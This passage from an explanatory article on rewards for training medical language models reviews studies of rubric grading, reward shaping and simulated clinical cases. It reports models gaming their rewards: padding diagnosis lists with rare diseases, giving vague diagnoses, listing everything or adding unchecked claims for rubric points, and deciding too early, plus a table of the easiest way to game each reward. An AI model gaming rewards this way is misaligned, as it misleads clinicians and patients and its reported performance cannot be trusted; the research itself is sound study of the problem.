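These rates are very uncertain, because no people labelled the faults and other models gave different figures. Five models' estimates of the share of bundled criteria ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%. The models barely agreed on which criteria were faulty, with an average kappa of 0.08 to 0.30 depending on the type of fault, but they agreed well, at 0.74 to 0.88, on whether an answer met a criterion.

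An experiment in the same paper gives firmer evidence. Dixit and Hosseini split each criterion of the form "at least one of the following" or "all of the following" into separate items that shared its points equally, then had the same grader mark the same answers again. Splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 percentage points in the conversations that contained them, while splitting the "all" criteria raised scores by 19 points.

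The ranking of six models stayed the same, so the bundling matters little to someone who only wants to know which model is best. It could matter more in training, which compares answers to the same question, because a shift of 16 points could easily determine which answer the model learns to imitate.

Dixit and Hosseini recommend that benchmark authors write bundled requirements as separate items, but that would be a mistake where the requirements are alternatives. For example, a rubric can accept either of two defensible treatments for a pregnant woman's bladder infection with the item "Recommends at least one of the following: fosfomycin, nitrofurantoin." If the writer splits this item in two, a reply that sensibly recommends one drug gets half the points, and a reply that recommends both gets all of them. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the writer may have intended "at least one of",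 and that clinicians would have to decide which scoring is better.

### Errors that nobody anticipated

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, which can be wrong only in the ways listed, a free-text answer can contain errors that no rubric writer anticipated. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how such errors affect the score. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. Another model then inserted one error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, and left the rest unchanged. The same grader scored both versions against the same rubric.

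The altered answers often got the same score as the originals. In one example, both versions got the same score even though one gave a hundred times the safe dose. Graders caught errors best when a criterion required them to check the relevant fact.

In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues used 490 pairs of correct and false answers to measure how reliably a detailed rubric gave the correct answer a higher score, where 1 means always and 0.5 is no better than chance. On the hardest pairs the result was 0.792. Removing the criteria that checked specific facts lowered it to 0.662 and raised the share of tied scores from 3.6% to 39%.

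Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and physiotherapists, checked 117 of the altered HealthBench answers. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Each answer had two reviewers, who agreed 69.2% of the time. Some of the inserted errors are themselves matters of judgment, such as advising someone to seek care too urgently, so a rubric isn't always flawed for leaving them out.

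Adding criteria for known types of error and checking claims against retrieved sources both helped, but each also flagged some of the original answers. Farrow and colleagues cite earlier work which found that training on rubric rewards can make answers more complete but less accurate. If an extra claim might earn points and is unlikely to lose any when false, training encourages a model to add it.

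A model can exploit the same weakness by writing long lists. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a blog post by allenlimd, criticises a widely quoted result in which an AI system scored 89% on a set of patient management cases and physicians scored 34%. The rubric gave points for 22 items and took nothing off for unnecessary tests, so a doctor who orders only the three tests that matter can't score well. The post doesn't show how much of the 55-point gap came from listing, but a model trained on such a rubric would quickly learn that longer answers score higher.

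### Rewards for asking the right questions

A reward can also depend on how the model reached its decision. *ResidencyRL* did this with simulated patients and a broad set of scores, so it is hard to tell what each part of the reward contributed. Two smaller projects used rewards simple enough to analyse.

Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 959 pathology cases. The model sees a patient's history and what the tissue looks like under a microscope, lists possible diagnoses and requests further tests. Another language model makes up plausible results, using real ones where the case report has them. If the confirmed diagnosis is in position $i$ on a list of length $n$, the model earns

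$$\frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how quickly the reward falls with position. At the first stage $\tau$ is 0.8. On a list of three diagnoses, the right one then earns 0.73 in first place, 0.21 in second and 0.06 in third. The model can also earn a bonus of 0.1 for requesting tests that would tell its candidates apart.

Hua and colleagues want the model to give a concise list that still covers the necessary possibilities, but the rewards for the positions on any list add up to 1, so a longer list only divides the same reward among more diagnoses. If three diagnoses have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, naming only the most likely one earns 0.60 on average, naming the top two earns 0.53, and naming all three earns 0.51. The bonus for useful tests can reverse this by raising the average for a list of two to 0.63, provided that a model naming only one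 diagnosis can't collect the bonus. The incentive to list more than one diagnosis therefore comes mostly from a small bonus assigned by another language model.

During training, the model learned to add rare diseases to every case and to give diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases. Some of its suggestions were impossible for the patient's sex. Hua and colleagues added a penalty of 0.3 for such answers. To detect vague answers, they compared each diagnosis with the alternatives considered in the original case report and penalised any that matched most of them.

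### Outcome rewards and early decisions

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, compared a reward for the final decision with one that also pays for informative questions. They trained MedGemma 4B on simulated cases in which the model can ask about one finding at a time before it commits to an action. Each question costs 0.03. With the outcome reward, the model earns a value $U$ for its action, given the patient's true condition, minus the cost of its questions. The denser reward adds credit for reducing uncertainty:

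$$R = U - 0.03\,n + \lambda \sum_t (H_{t-1} - H_t)$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $H_t$ is the uncertainty about the patient's condition after question $t$, measured as entropy, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the credit. Murphy and Saenz used this credit only in training and tested every version on $U - 0.03\,n$.

The table shows results on 60 new cases of chest or abdominal pain. For moderate-risk cases, it gives the share in which at least one of twelve attempts came within 0.03 of the best possible strategy, which uses about four questions per case.

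| Training | Average score | Score on high-risk cases | Moderate-risk cases handled well at least once | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Added credit for informative questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Separate training for asking and deciding | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

The outcome reward raised the model's average score but also trained it to ask fewer questions. In one emergency case, the best strategy is to check four findings before starting treatment, which scores 0.83. The outcome-trained model most often asked a single question, admitted the patient without emergency treatment and scored 0.17. Deciding early still raised the average score because most patients are not emergencies.

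The moderate-risk column is the best evidence for the denser reward because it covers 35 cases and includes three training runs for each of the two rewards being compared. Only two of the 60 cases were high-risk, so the high-risk column provides little evidence beyond those two patients. The last row comes from a single run, in which the model learned to ask more questions than the best strategy does.

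The credit also needs careful tuning. In a second task, the model chose a dose of blood thinner, and a useful question reduced the entropy by about 0.33. With $\lambda$ at 0.03, that question earns a credit of 0.01, which is less than the penalty for asking, and the model asked only 1.2 questions per case. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the credit is 0.066, so the model gains reward by asking even when the answer can't change the decision, and it asked 4.1 questions per case. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the credit is just above the penalty, and the model asked 2.7 questions, close to the best strategy's 3.0. Its average score was still slightly below the untrained model's, because extra information makes little difference in this task.

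The dosing task has the same trade-off as the case of the man who keeps falling, since a higher dose means fewer clots but more bleeding. Murphy and Saenz settle it with a table of values they chose themselves, which they don't present as estimates of real outcomes. Patients who weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed differently would need different tables. A developer could train a model on several tables and have it ask each patient what matters most, but the simulated patients in this task have no preferences.

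### Choosing among the four

| Reward | Main cost | Room for disagreement | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text against a reference | A model's verdict on every answer | Almost none | Vague answers, or several answers at once |
| Panel of experts | Many experts for every question | The most, if the model reports probabilities | Giving every question a typical split |
| Rubric | Writing criteria for each question, then grading | Some, if the writer allows for alternatives | Listing everything, with unchecked claims |
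| Process in simulated care | Building the simulator and valuing outcomes | Little, with one set of values | Deciding too early or asking too much |

Using a panel for every question would be very expensive. At the pace of Google's doctors, a panel of ten would need more than 7,000 hours to answer MedQA's 10,178 training questions. A developer could keep the answer key for questions with one right answer and pay for a panel only where experts disagree. If that were 7% of the questions, the panel would need about 500 hours. But exam questions are a poor source of such disagreement because their writers removed most of it. The panel's time would be better spent on real cases, which experts would also have to help choose.
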